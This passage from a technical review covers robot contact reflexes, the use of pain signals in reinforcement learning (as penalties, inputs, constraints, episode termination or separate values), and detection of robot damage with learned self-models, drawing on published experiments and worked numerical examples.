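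The more serious problem is that the reflex participants favoured for safety can press harder on the person or object that triggered it. Some participants noticed that in certain postures the location-dependent reflex moved one part of the arm towards them while another part withdrew. Babayeva and colleagues add that the uniform reflex has a similar fault. Both reflexes fold the arm towards its base, which in some postures pushes the touched pad into the contact. Only the Cartesian reflex always moves the touched pad away, and Babayeva and colleagues recommend giving this more weight where actual safety matters more than perceived safety.

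The study measured opinions, not contact forces or damage. The participants touched the arm deliberately and knew it would react, so people might judge the same movements differently after an unexpected collision.

### What happens to the task

All three Prague reflexes suspend the task, which is an excessive response to a light knock. *Robot Contact Reflexes* (Vorndamme, Figueredo and Haddadin, 2022) and the later *Safe Robot Reflexes* (Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues, 2025) classify reflexes by how much of the task they preserve.

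A task-preserving reflex changes only the timing. The arm follows the same path and applies the same forces in the same order, but slower or faster. For example, the arm may slow down when someone brushes against it.

A task-relaxing reflex departs from the planned motion only in some directions. For example, an arm with seven joints has one more than it needs to place its hand, so it can swing its elbow away from a contact while the hand continues along its path.

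All other reflexes, including retracting and going limp, are task-abandoning. Vorndamme and colleagues also classify stopping as task-abandoning because a stopped arm, although it has not left its path, cannot finish the task unless a person restarts it.

Their system selects among these groups according to the severity of the contact. Light contact triggers a task-preserving or task-relaxing reflex, while severe or repeated contact triggers a task-abandoning one. After a task-abandoning reflex, the arm waits for a signal to resume, then retraces its path to the point of collision before continuing. This path is known to be free because the arm has just travelled it. The program halts the arm in advance if it finds that no available reflex would be safe in a collision that could happen next.

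Choosing a suitable reflex requires knowing more than the pressure. Vorndamme and colleagues also consider what the arm is holding, whether the thing it hit can move away, and what lies nearby. An arm that goes limp while holding an open container, for instance, may tip it over, so one of their reflexes keeps the hand's orientation fixed but otherwise lets it drift freely. They assume that the designers know these details in advance or that sensors supply them, and they concede that recognising arbitrary contact situations remains difficult.

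### Stopping, yielding and retreating

According to Haddadin, most robots respond to a collision by stopping until a person intervenes. In *Why robots need reflexes*, an interview published by the Technical University of Munich, he points out that stopping would be disastrous on a hot stove. Measurements from the 2022 work show that stopping is also a poor response to pressure.

TUM's *IROS 2022 Experiment Description* gives the results. A robot arm ran into a force-measuring device whose spring and rubber cover imitated a human forehead, calf or belly. The team tried nine reflexes at four speeds on all three, ten times each. The table shows five of the reflexes at 0.25 metres per second against the calf.

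| Reflex | Peak force (N) | Mean force from 0.5 s after contact (N) | Energy exchanged (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 121 | 54 | 0.39 |
| Stop, then retract | 121 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| Retract the joints | 119 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| Retract the hand in a straight line | 118 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Go limp | 120 | 0.1 | 0.14 |

The choice of reflex had almost no effect on the peak force, but speed had a large effect. Against the imitation forehead, peaks were below 20 newtons at 0.04 metres per second and around 145 newtons at 0.25 metres per second. The reflex did change how much force remained after the peak. An arm that stopped kept pressing with about 50 newtons, roughly the weight of 5 kilograms, while all the other reflexes removed almost all of the force.

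The experiments concerned injuries to people, but they are also relevant to robot damage, because the arm receives the same force it exerts. A reflex of this kind can protect a robot from prolonged crushing, but not from the initial blow. To soften the blow, designers have to limit the arm's speed, reduce its weight or pad it.

A retreating arm may hit something behind it. In the 2025 study, Vorndamme and colleagues had an arm strike an obstacle from below, with an imitation hand about 3.5 centimetres beneath it. Two reflexes in which the arm yields in proportion to the push exceeded the speed limits. One retraction drove the arm into the imitation hand, although the force stayed within the limits. Stopping and going limp did best among the ten reflexes overall. The team also counted speed, distance travelled and second collisions, on which a stopped arm scores well, so this result only seems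 to contradict the 2022 measurements. The team judged that stopping could still clamp a hand against a table.

People take account of what is behind them when they pull away from pain. In a study that Kuehn describes in TUM's interview, volunteers had to pull their hand back from a slap without hitting an obstacle with their elbow. They withdrew differently when they knew the obstacle would hurt as much as the slap. None of the Prague reflexes receives information about what is behind the arm, so each can move the arm from one harmful contact into another.

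### How fast a reflex has to be

*Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Škerlj and Haddadin, 2026) describes a reflex engine that switches a robot from its task to another mode of control in less than 0.1 milliseconds. A widely used open-source control package took about 210 milliseconds on average. The engine is faster because it loads every mode in advance, so switching only means pointing the program at a different one. In 30 collisions with a rigid surface, a robot arm using the engine went limp and relieved the force in about 122 milliseconds, less time than the standard package took on average to switch modes.

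The same engine protects the arm from its own movements. In 70 trials, Škerlj and Haddadin drove one joint at a time towards the limit of its range. A reflex started 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) before the limit, and the joint stopped after another 0.08 radians on average. No joint reached its limit, where the manufacturer's emergency stop would have locked the arm.

Even this engine did not reduce the first peak, which Škerlj and Haddadin place in the first 10 to 20 milliseconds and believe no controller can reduce. But Wang, Li and colleagues reported in *ReflexArc* (November 2026) that a reflex can reduce it. They fitted a Unitree G1 humanoid robot with patches of pressure-sensitive fabric, each with 128 sensing points read 300 times a second. Their program detects a contact within 5 milliseconds, calculates a whole-body withdrawal in less than 4, and sends it to the motors within 10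 milliseconds of the collision.

The team had the robot swing its arm down onto a box. The first force peak was 14.3 newtons with the fast reflex and 21.6 newtons when they delayed the same reflex by 20 milliseconds. The delay also more than doubled the impulse, which is the force added up over time. This result is compatible with the finding of Vorndamme and colleagues, who had allowed for heavily padded robots as an exception. Soft material between the robot and the obstacle can delay the peak by a few tens of milliseconds, which gives a very fast reflex time to act. On a hard, bare arm, the peak would probably still come too soon for the reflex to reduce it.

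Such speed makes the reflex less selective. Wang and colleagues note that a harmful contact becomes clearly recognisable only two or three readings (7 to 10 milliseconds) after it begins, which is too late. Their program therefore reacts to the first faint reading in which a compact group of neighbouring points responds together. This requirement filters out vibration in the fabric, but the program cannot distinguish a contact about to become violent from one that will stay gentle. The Prague arm, by contrast, grades its response to the pressure, but with 40 milliseconds between readings it will often miss the peak.

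### When the policy cancels the reflex

A humanoid can't switch off its task policy during a withdrawal, because that policy also keeps it upright. The policy and the reflex therefore have to command the same joints at the same time, and their commands easily conflict. Designers train such policies to follow a planned motion despite shoves and stumbles, so the policy corrects the withdrawal as it would any other deviation from the plan.

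Wang and colleagues solve this by hiding the reflex from the policy. If the reflex bends the elbow by 20 degrees, the program subtracts 20 degrees from the elbow angle that it passes to the policy, then adds 20 degrees to the policy's command before sending it to the motor. The reflex doesn't appear in the policy's input, so the policy doesn't counteract it. This is not quite enough, because the withdrawal also changes how the body moves afterwards. During training, the team also penalised the policy for departing from what it would have done without the reflex.

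With both measures removed, the policy counteracted the reflex, and the average withdrawal over most of the following second shrank from 11.1 to 6.7 centimetres. A separate measure, exposing the policy to reflexes during training, mattered more for balance. Without it, the robot completed only 82% of trials, compared with 99% for the full system.

A single change of posture can't move the robot away from an obstacle, so the policy also takes over after the reflex and learns to walk the robot clear in the next few seconds. When the robot's foot hits a step, the robot pulls it back and then steps up, as a person who has stumbled would. The reflex also works under remote control, so it can move a limb against the operator's command.

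Even the complete system touched the same obstacle again in 59% of trials. The patches cover the wrists, elbows, knees, chest, back and tops of the feet, where collisions are most frequent. A blow anywhere else triggers no reflex.

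## Pain as a penalty, an input or a limit in learning

A robot needs the pain signal during training if it is to avoid harmful contacts, not only withdraw from them. Designers have put the signal in five places. In the formulas below, r is the task reward, p the pain signal, s the state, a the action, π the policy, γ the discount factor and V the value of a state. Qᵣ and Qₚ predict how much reward and pain will follow an action. The signal p can come from a sensor or from a danger model, which is a learned predictor of damage.

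| Use of the pain signal | Formula | What the designers set |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | reward = r − λp | the weight λ |
| Input | a = π(s, p) | the form in which the policy receives p |
| Damage constraint | maximise the expected sum of r while the expected sum of p stays at or below d | the limit d |
| Ending the episode | target for V(s) = r + γ(1 − q)V(s′) | how the probability of ending, q, depends on p |
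| Separate value | score of a = Qᵣ(s, a) − Qₚ(s, a) | how to scale the two values |

### The price of damage

Subtracting a penalty is the simplest of the five, and designers of walking robots still do it routinely. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), which concerns training methods for legged robots, gives this term for the joints:

w · Σ [max(q − q_max, 0) + max(q_min − q, 0)]

The sum runs over all joints, q is a joint's angle, and w is a negative weight. The term is zero while every joint stays between its two soft limits, and the penalty grows in proportion to how far a joint goes past either limit. The reward also has separately weighted terms for unwanted contacts, sliding feet, joint acceleration and abrupt changes of command.

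Using pain as a penalty requires choosing how much weight to give it against the other terms in the reward. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes a walking reward from earlier work by Schumacher and colleagues, which subtracts penalties for effort and "pain" from a reward for speed. Schumacher's group needed an extensive search to set its four weights, and they were looking for the most human-looking gait, which is not necessarily the least damaging one.

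A learning agent can infer its pain penalty instead of reading it from a sensor. In *Exploration Through Introspection* (2026), the penalty is the probability that the agent is in a hidden state called "pain", which it infers from all its observations so far. The agent counts an observation as harmful when a score based on its rewards and expectations falls below zero. This signal reflects disappointing results, so a robot using it would still need a sensor to detect damage.

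Whatever p measures, λ sets how much task reward the robot loses per unit of damage. Suppose a task earns 10 points and causes 3 units of damage. The robot's total is 10 − 3λ, which is positive as long as λ is below 10/3, about 3.3. At λ = 3.2 the robot gains 0.4 by doing the task. At λ = 3.4 it loses 0.2, so the best policy is not to do the task. If every useful task causes about that much damage, the robot stands still, and more training won't help, because standing still maximizes the reward its designers specified.

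Freezing can also happen at much lower weights, because a beginner takes more damage than an expert. Suppose that early in training the robot succeeds once in five attempts and takes 6 units of damage per attempt. With λ = 1, an attempt is worth 0.2 × 10 − 6 = −4 on average. The robot may then learn to stop trying before it finds the skilled way to do the task, which would have earned 7.

In *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy*, Wang and Uchibe (2024) trained an agent that froze in a small simulated maze. The agent lost 0.1 points each time it hit a wall and received no reward, even for reaching the goal. One of its five actions was to stop. In a single training run, it moved quickly to the goal at first, then found two safe squares and stayed on them for long periods. This was a good solution, since staying there avoided collisions and leaving earned no reward.

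### When a crash is cheaper than the task

A penalty that is too small relative to the other penalties causes a different failure. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step for the energy it uses, its task takes 100 steps, and a crash loses 50 points and ends the episode. Finishing the task loses 100 points and crashing on the first step loses 50, so the highest-scoring policy is to crash immediately. With fewer than 50 steps left, finishing would lose fewer points than crashing, but a robot trained on these numbers would never get that far.

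Discounting changes the result only if it is steep. With γ = 0.99, the 100 steps subtract about 63 points from the return as calculated at the start, and crashing still gives the higher return. With γ = 0.98, they subtract about 43 points and the robot finishes, but it also neglects damage that builds up slowly.

Raising the crash penalty above 100 points would prevent the crash, but it can make the robot freeze again. Suppose the crash does 20 units of damage, so that its 50-point penalty corresponds to λ = 2.5. A penalty above 100 points requires λ to exceed 5. The robot would then refuse the earlier task, which earns 10 points for 3 units of damage and which it should accept. No single value of λ both prevents the crash and keeps the task, so the designers have to change something else, for example by adding a reward of more than 50 points for finishing.

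Another repair is to keep charging the robot after the crash. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) treats an unsafe state as one that the robot can never leave and where it loses C points at every step. Safe actions then always score higher than unsafe ones if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards per step, and H is the most steps that can pass between the action that makes a crash unavoidable and the crash itself. With rewards between −1 and 0, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, C has to be just over 1.1. That looks small, but the robot pays it forever, which adds up to about 111 discounted points. The worst safe future costs 100.

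Using the formula requires knowing H and the range of the rewards. *ROSARL* (2023) describes an agent that estimates a sufficient penalty while it learns. In one test in a simulated grid, the agent received its current estimate as the reward whenever it stepped into lava. Such a penalty is meant to be large enough to make the agent avoid unsafe states altogether. This suits crashes better than ordinary wear, because some wear is worth accepting.

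### Ending the episode on purpose

The crash was attractive because it ended a series of losses. If the robot expects gains instead, designers can use ending the episode as a punishment. *CaT* (Constraints as Terminations; Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) gave each constraint violation some probability of cutting off all future reward. This required only small changes to standard methods such as PPO, and a real four-legged robot, Solo, crossed difficult obstacles with the resulting policy.

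The formula in the table gives the size of this punishment. If the next state is worth 20 points, γ is 0.99 and a hard contact gives a 30% probability of termination, the contact lowers the expected return by 0.3 × 0.99 × 20, or about 6 points. The designers don't set this amount directly, because it depends on how much future reward the robot stands to lose. The same contact is therefore punished more when the robot is doing well.

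If the next state is worth −20 points, the same contact gains the robot about 6 points. A reward made up mainly of penalties would therefore train the robot to seek violations, for the same reason that the robot in the previous example crashed. This method needs rewards that keep the expected future reward positive.

### The Nao arm experiment

All these penalties change the reward the robot is trained to maximise, but the pain signal can instead be supplied as an input, which leaves the reward unchanged. In 2017, Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulation, using a simplified arm of Nao, a small humanoid robot. The arm had only a shoulder and an elbow joint, and its task was to bring the hand within 10 millimetres of a target in at most ten steps.

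The specified hazard was a joint near the end of its range. The pain signal began in the outermost 10% of the range on each side and rose towards the limit according to

n = e^(−½(x/m)²)

where x is the distance from the limit and m the width of the zone. The shoulder turns through 94 degrees, so each of its zones is 9.4 degrees wide. At the limit the signal is 1, at the inner edge of the zone it is still 0.61, and beyond that it drops to zero.

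The team trained the arm under four conditions. In the first, it received only a reward of 10 points for reaching the target. The second added a penalty of up to 0.1 points per step, proportional to the two joints' pain signals. The third had no penalty, but the neural networks received each joint's pain signal as an input. The fourth had both the penalty and the input. A search program tuned the settings for each condition over 50 rounds, judging them only by final accuracy. The researchers then trained the arm ten times with each condition's best settings, each time for 20 passes through 1,000 practice reaches.

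The table shows how each condition differed from the arm that had only the reward. A minus sign means less error or less pain signal. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the condition had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Added to the reward | Final positioning error | Error summed over training | Final pain signal | Pain signal summed over training |
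|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | −7% (p = 0.96) | +44% (p < 0.001) | +23% (p = 0.44) | +50% (p < 0.001) |
| Input | −31% (p = 0.15) | −1% (p > 0.99) | −22% (p = 0.49) | −3% (p = 0.90) |
| Penalty and input | −9% (p = 0.93) | +19% (p = 0.03) | +18% (p = 0.64) | +27% (p < 0.001) |

The clearest result is that the penalty slowed learning. During training, the arm penalized for approaching its joint limits also accumulated 50% more pain signal than the unpenalized arm, the opposite of the intended effect. In a simulator this only uses computing time, but a real arm would have undergone the extra strain.

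The evidence that sensing pain helps is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, the input reduced error, pain and the length of movements. The 31% drop in error is large, about 12 millimetres from an average of 39, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 3-millimetre increase to a 27-millimetre decrease. The drop in the final pain signal is even less certain. The input has a clear advantage over the penalty, though, since the arm that sensed pain ended up with 36% less of it than the arm that was penalized for it (p = 0.02).

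The pain signal gave the networks no new information, because it can be calculated from the joint angles they already received. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the extra inputs help by making similar situations easier for a network to tell apart.

They attribute the harm from the penalty to combining reward and punishment into a single number. A reward of 100 with a punishment of 90 gives the same total as a reward of 10 with no punishment. That can't have happened within a single step of this experiment, because the reward was either 0 or 10 and the penalty never exceeded 0.1. The training method may be a better explanation. It changed the actor only after an action turned out better than predicted, so a penalty could lower the critic's estimates but could not directly push the policy away from a harmful action. PPO also learns from actions that turn out worse than predicted,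 so the slowdown may not occur with the methods engineers use to train robots now.

Later in 2017, the same team tested whether the shape of the pain signal had caused the problem. In *The effects on adaptive behaviour of negatively valenced signals in reinforcement learning*, Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter (2017) repeated the experiment with four shapes: a signal that appeared only at the limit, a straight ramp, the original curve and a "smooth" curve. All four slowed learning. With the smooth curve, the error summed over training was 71% higher than with the reward alone. After training, the arm with the smooth penalty had the lowest average error of any condition, 24 millimetres against 39 for the reward alone, and less than half the pain signal, but no condition differed significantly from the reward-only arm.

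It is unclear which shape produced the best result, because the paper implies that the smooth curve fades out at the edge of the pain zone, but under the printed formula it still has 95% of its full strength there. It therefore drops off more sharply than the original. The signal that appeared only at the limit did worst on nearly every measure, although it was the most common form of punishment in the field.

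An earlier study by Tamosiunaite, Asfour and Wörgötter found that a penalty at the joint limits made an arm learn to reach faster. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues suspect the result was luck, because that study used one starting position and one target at a time and did not tune its settings systematically. Their experiment covers many targets, but only one simulated arm and one training method.

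### MaxPain and the worst case

A robot can learn reward and pain separately and combine them only when it chooses an action, which may preserve information that merging them earlier would lose. Elfwing and Seymour proposed this in *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots* (2017) and called their algorithm MaxPain. They argue that ordinary learning underestimates danger because it assumes the robot will act as well as possible from the next step on. A robot with its hand next to a hot stove then predicts no pain, since the best next move is to pull the hand away. MaxPain instead predicts how bad the pain could get.

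Fujita, Yagishita and colleagues (2020), in *Computational Characteristics of the Striatal Dopamine System Described by Reinforcement Learning*, write out the rules. There are two prediction errors, one for reward and one for pain:

δᵣ = max(r, 0) + γᵣQᵣ(s′, a′) − Qᵣ(s, a)

δₚ = max(−r, 0) + γₚQₚ(s′, b) − Qₚ(s, a)

Here r is the combined reward, positive for gains and negative for harm. a′ is the action the robot takes next, and b is the next state's action with the lowest combined value, Qᵣ − Qₚ. Each error corrects its own Q in the usual way. The robot then usually picks an action with a high combined value. Fujita and colleagues report that they used the same update rules as Elfwing and Seymour but left out the step that normalised the two values before combining them.

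Wang and Uchibe describe the pain rule differently. In their version, the prediction uses the next state's most painful action, regardless of its reward. Suppose the next state offers one action with 5 units of pain and 10 of reward, and another with 1 unit of pain and no reward. Their combined values are 5 and −1, so Fujita's rule uses the second action and passes back a pain of 1. Wang and Uchibe's rule passes back 5. Under Fujita's rule, a large reward can keep a serious hazard out of the pain prediction, which is the problem MaxPain was supposed to solve.

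Wang and Uchibe's maze shows what the worst case adds. With the ordinary best-case rule, every square had a value of 0, because an agent that acts well never hits a wall. With the worst-case rule and γ = 0.9, squares beside a wall had a value of −1, which is what the agent would lose by running into the wall forever:

−0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −1

Squares one step further away had a value of −0.9, and the safest squares had −0.81. This gives the agent a map of danger that extends beyond the walls, which it can use to avoid danger by moving towards the squares where the worst case is mildest.

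To combine the map with a goal, Wang and Uchibe mix two policies:

π = wπ₊ + (1 − w)π₋

Here π₊ seeks reward, π₋ avoids pain and w lies between 0 and 1. In simulations of TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, w was either 0 or 1 at each moment, depending on whether the predicted reward or the predicted pain was larger. Near a wall, the pain-avoiding policy could take over completely. The weight w still sets a trade-off between damage and reward, and at w = 0 the robot behaves like the agent that parked itself on a safe square. But if the two values are learned independently, designers can change w without retraining the robot.

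A drawback is that the reward-seeking policy learns nothing from pain. Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, therefore let each policy shape the other during training. The probability of an action under the reward-seeking policy is now proportional to

π₋(a) · e^(ηQᵣ(s, a))

where η sets how strongly the predicted reward counts. If the avoiding policy gives a safe action a probability of 0.9 and a risky one 0.1, the predicted reward has to favour the risky one by a factor of 9 before the two become equally likely.

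In three simulated mazes, the TurtleBot3 earned 5 points for reaching the goal and lost 0.5 for a collision. The coupled policies found routes of competitive length and had steadier collision rates than the 2024 version, though they learned a little more slowly at first. In simpler grid mazes, the coupling had made each policy strongly favor certain actions early in training, before there was much evidence for them. This kept the pain values from spreading, and the agent took shortcuts close to the walls. Mixing each policy with a random one largely fixed this.

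*Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* suggests a possible biological reason to keep pain separate: a distinct punishment system could let an animal set a lower bound on its losses while it explores. MaxPain and its successors don't provide such a bound. Wang and Uchibe point out that these methods learn from failures, so the robot has to collide with things to learn what causes pain.

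### Limits instead of weights

A damage constraint sets the bound directly, through the limit d. A common way to enforce the limit keeps the penalty formula but adjusts the weight automatically after each round of training:

λ ← max(0, λ + β(D − d))

D is the robot's recent average damage, and β sets the size of the adjustment. The weight rises while D is above the limit and falls while D is below it.

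If the limit is an average of 2 units of damage per episode, the task worth 10 points for 3 units of damage exceeds it. While the robot always does the task, D is 3 and the weight rises. At about 3.3 the task is no longer worth doing, so D drops to 0 and the weight falls. The weight settles around 3.3, and the robot does the task in two-thirds of the episodes. The designers don't have to work out the exchange rate, only how much damage is acceptable, which they can often express in degrees, newtons or another unit they can measure.

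Legged robots provide most of the practical evidence. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, trained controllers for several robots with different bodies, tested them in simulation and on hardware, and had only one reward coefficient to tune. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) applies the idea to Bolt, a two-legged robot that balances on feet the size of a point. Its reward covers only how well the robot matches the commanded speed and turning rate. For speed, the term is

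e^(−‖v* − v‖²/σ²)

where v* is the commanded velocity, v the actual one and σ a scaling factor. Safety, posture and gait are all constraints. The contrast with the long list of weighted penalties in *Bridging the Gap* is considerable, although that list dates from a year later, so constraints have not displaced hand-set weights.

A middle course is to use penalties whose weights adapt during learning. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) distinguishes these from penalties with fixed weights and proposes an adaptive method for walking robots, because ordinary reinforcement learning cannot guarantee that a robot will stay upright or within its physical limits, either while it learns or afterwards. The self-adjusting weight above doesn't fully solve this either, because it rises only after the robot has exceeded the limit.

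A damage limit has different effects depending on whether it applies to every episode or to the average. In the earlier example, a robot could save energy by crashing, which does 20 units of damage. A limit of 5 units in every episode permits the useful task, which does 3 units, and rules out the crash. No single penalty weight could do both. A limit of 5 units on average would let the robot crash in a quarter of its episodes, and the energy penalty would favor doing so. An average limit suits wear, which adds up gradually, but a limit on damage that can destroy a part in one blow has to hold at every moment. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* takes this stricter approach and recasts Schumacher's walking problem with constraints that apply at each instant.

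Strict limits can make a robot freeze too. If the designers set d to zero and every way of doing the task causes a little damage, the only policy that stays within the limit is to stand still.

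## Learning to recognise damage and foresee it

Penalties, inputs and limits all depend on a pain signal, which in the systems described so far came from a dedicated sensor or from a formula for one hazard. A robot can also detect damage with ordinary cameras and joint sensors, by predicting what they should read after each movement and treating a large mismatch as a sign of injury. With experience, it can learn what tends to come before an injury.

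### Predicting the next reading

A robot that learns to recognise and foresee damage needs a self-model, a learned function that predicts its sensor readings from its current state and next command. To train the self-model, the robot makes random movements, called motor babbling, and records the sensor readings that follow each command. A good self-model's predictions stay close to the readings while the body is intact. If a leg breaks, the same commands produce a different motion, and the gap between predictions and readings grows.

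*Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (Hu, Chen and Lipson, 2022) tested damage detection on a four-legged robot with a camera aimed at the ground. One network predicted how the body would move and turn after a command, and another worked out from the camera images how it had actually moved. The researchers then fitted a hind leg with its last segment cut in half. The robot veered right when commanded to walk forward, and the gap between predicted and actual motion revealed the fault.

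A self-model can also predict a robot's shape. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (Hu, Lin and Lipson, 2023), a robot arm learned from video what it should look like at any combination of joint angles. When the team replaced one link with a bent one, the camera image no longer matched the prediction. The earlier self-model in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2021) could also detect and locate damage, but it needed five depth cameras instead of one ordinary camera.

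A robot can detect some damage without a self-model. *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) describes a walking robot that reports damage if its body tilt fluctuates by more than 5 degrees for 2 seconds. This was enough to detect the loss of two legs. The 5-degree limit came from experiments on a healthy robot, and rougher ground or a livelier gait might push the tilt past it even when every leg is intact.

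### Staged injuries on a Nao robot

Feng and Zeng (2022), in *A brain-inspired robot pain model based on a spiking neural network*, built the comparison from simulated neurons that add up their inputs and fire when the total crosses a threshold. The neurons form six modules:

- The state module represents the arm's posture, inferred from its previous posture and the last command.
- The prediction module represents what the sensors should read in that posture.
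- The sensory module represents what they do read.
- The error module fires if the two disagree.
- The pain module fires if the error module does.
- The cue module represents what the camera sees nearby, such as a black object.

The quantity behind the pain signal is a sum of squared errors, which Feng and Zeng call free energy after a theory of how the brain works:

E = (sᵥ − gᵥ(φ))² + (sⱼ − gⱼ(φ))² + (φ − g(φ′, a′))²

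Here φ is the estimated posture, sᵥ is the hand's position in the camera image, and sⱼ is the set of joint angles. The functions gᵥ and gⱼ give the readings expected in that posture, and g(φ′, a′) is the posture expected after the previous posture φ′ and command a′.

In the network, a sensory neuron excites each error neuron, and the corresponding prediction neuron inhibits it. If the hand appears where the network predicted, the excitation and inhibition cancel out. If it appears elsewhere, the sensory neuron for that place excites an error neuron that nothing inhibits. If a sense stops sending signals, nothing excites the error neurons and no error results, so the network could miss a dead sensor. The Hong Kong skin detects a dead sensor from its missing pulses.

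Feng and Zeng tested the network on the left arm of a Nao and staged both injuries to avoid harming the robot. They left the elbow out of the model and trained the network with the arm straight, so that an ordinary bend of the elbow counted as a fracture. When a black object bent the elbow, the hand appeared in the wrong place and the robot said "OUCH!" To imitate a motor failure, the second injury, the program stopped carrying out commands as soon as the object touched the arm. The hand stayed still although the network predicted it would move, and the robot said "OUCH!" again.

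The camera saw the black object both times, and the network learned to link it to the pain signal. The learning rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, changes the strength w of the connection between two neurons according to which fires first:

Δw = 0.5 · e^(−t/10) if the cue neuron fires t milliseconds before the pain neuron

Δw = −0.1 · e^(−t/10) if it fires t milliseconds after

A cue that arrives 5 milliseconds before the pain signal strengthens the connection by about 0.30, while one that arrives 5 milliseconds after the signal weakens the connection by only 0.06. After this training, the sight of the object alone made the pain module fire, and the robot moved to avoid the object.

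Feng and Zeng programmed the avoidance movement, and the robot learned only when to use it. They also acknowledge that they ran the tasks under conditions they had designed and had not yet verified the model's robustness.

The rule may also make false associations hard to unlearn. Once the object alone triggers the pain module, the cue neuron fires just before the pain neuron every time the object appears. If learning stays on, the formula strengthens the connection each time, even though nothing has happened to the arm, so the robot can't learn that the object is harmless.

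Feng and Zeng write that their model gives robots a "human-like pain capacity". As evidence, they report that its activity rises and falls at the same moments as activity in an earlier model of the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region involved in pain and prediction errors. But they designed their model's modules to fire at those moments, so the resemblance is weak evidence about the brain and no evidence that the robot feels anything.

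### Moved cameras and heavy loads

A mismatch shows that a prediction was wrong, but not why. If someone knocks the Nao's camera, the hand appears in the wrong place and the network produces a pain signal, even though the arm is fine. Comparing the camera with the joint sensors can't distinguish this from damage that has bent the arm, because their readings conflict in both cases. A third reference can help, such as the rest of the picture, which shifts if the camera has moved but not if the arm is bent.

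The survey *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (2021) describes a controller that tracks the prediction error for each sensor. On a simulated arm with two joints, it detected a frozen joint sensor and a misaligned camera, and then ignored whichever sensor was faulty. But it also raised false alarms, because its estimate of the arm's position was biased towards the target position, so a new target could increase the errors even when no sensor was faulty. In *Fault-tolerant Control of Robot Manipulators with Sensory Faults using Unbiased Active Inference* (2021), Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues removed this bias, also in simulation.

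An unmodelled load can similarly be mistaken for a push when contact is inferred from joint torques. If an arm stretched out horizontally picks up a 2-kilogram object half a metre from its shoulder, the object adds about 2 × 9.8 × 0.5 = 9.8 newton-metres to the torque at the shoulder. A person pressing down at the same point with 20 newtons adds 10 newton-metres. *Rapid Mismatch Estimation via Neural Network Informed Variational Inference* (2025) estimates the object's mass and centre of mass while the arm moves, so that the controller can compensate for them.

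Mismatches occur even when nothing touches the arm. In *Learning-Enhanced Observer for Sensorless Task-Null-Space Compliant Control* (2026), a real arm moved in a circle with no outside force on it, yet the estimated disturbance varied strongly with its posture because of friction and other effects missing from the model. *Force-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Sensorless Force Estimation for Wheeled-Legged Loco-Manipulation* (2026) points out that on legged robots the estimate also includes forces from the ground. Designers have to set the damage threshold above these normal errors, so damage with a smaller effect goes unnoticed.

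### Relearning a damaged body

After real damage, the old self-model stays wrong, so the robot can't use it to plan movements. The four-legged robot with the cut leg could walk forward again after relearning its model, but this took about 30 minutes of random movement, or 7,000 steps, which is a long time to keep moving on a broken leg.

Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, warn that a partly broken robot is likely to deteriorate while it adapts. They cut and melted a soft robotic wrist whose plastic actuators have a lattice structure. They also repaired it with glue, which changes its behaviour too. Their program combines the predictions of models for several typical kinds of damage, choosing the weights that best fit the new measurements. This takes only seconds of data, and it reduced the error measure for the wrist's force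 predictions by up to 90%. The program can adapt this quickly because the team had first collected about six hours of measurements from intact and damaged actuators. It also needs a force sensor or a known weight in order to adapt.

Once the robot has relearned its self-model to fit the broken leg, its predictions are correct again and the mismatch that produces the pain signal disappears, although the leg is still broken. A robot that should keep sparing the leg therefore needs a separate record of the damage.

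### Predicting a disturbance from camera images

All these methods detect damage after it has happened. To give a robot some warning, *Robots that anticipate pain* (Sur and Ben Amor, 2017) uses a mismatch detector to train a second network that predicts disturbances from camera images. Sur's master's thesis of the same name (2017) gives the details.

The detector is a self-model of a seven-jointed robot arm. It makes several predictions for each command with random parts of the network switched off, and the spread of the predictions shows how uncertain it is. The disturbance score is

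D = ‖τ‖, where τᵢ = e^(δᵢ − 2vᵢ)

Here δᵢ is the mismatch in the i-th reading and vᵢ is the variance of the predictions for it. A mismatch therefore counts for less where the predictions are more uncertain, and the exponential makes large mismatches stand out.

The second network receives a series of small images along with the arm's recent states and commands. It estimates the chance of a disturbance at each of the next ten time steps, which span 2 seconds. It is trained to predict the detector's scores, so nobody has to label the images.

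In the main experiment, people walked up to a Baxter robot and touched its moving arm, but in 40 to 50% of cases they only pretended to and turned back. Sur developed the network using data from ten people and tested it on three others. With a depth camera, the network predicted 80% of disturbances one step ahead and 65% ten steps ahead, but only 45% of its one-step warnings and 25% of its ten-step warnings were correct. Sur attributes most of the errors to slightly early warnings, which matter less than warnings followed by no contact. The feints caused some of the false warnings.

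In a simulated test, the network learned to predict collisions with a bar that rotated clockwise. When the bar rotated the other way, the share of correct warnings fell from 46% to 7%, and the predictions were hardly better than guesses.

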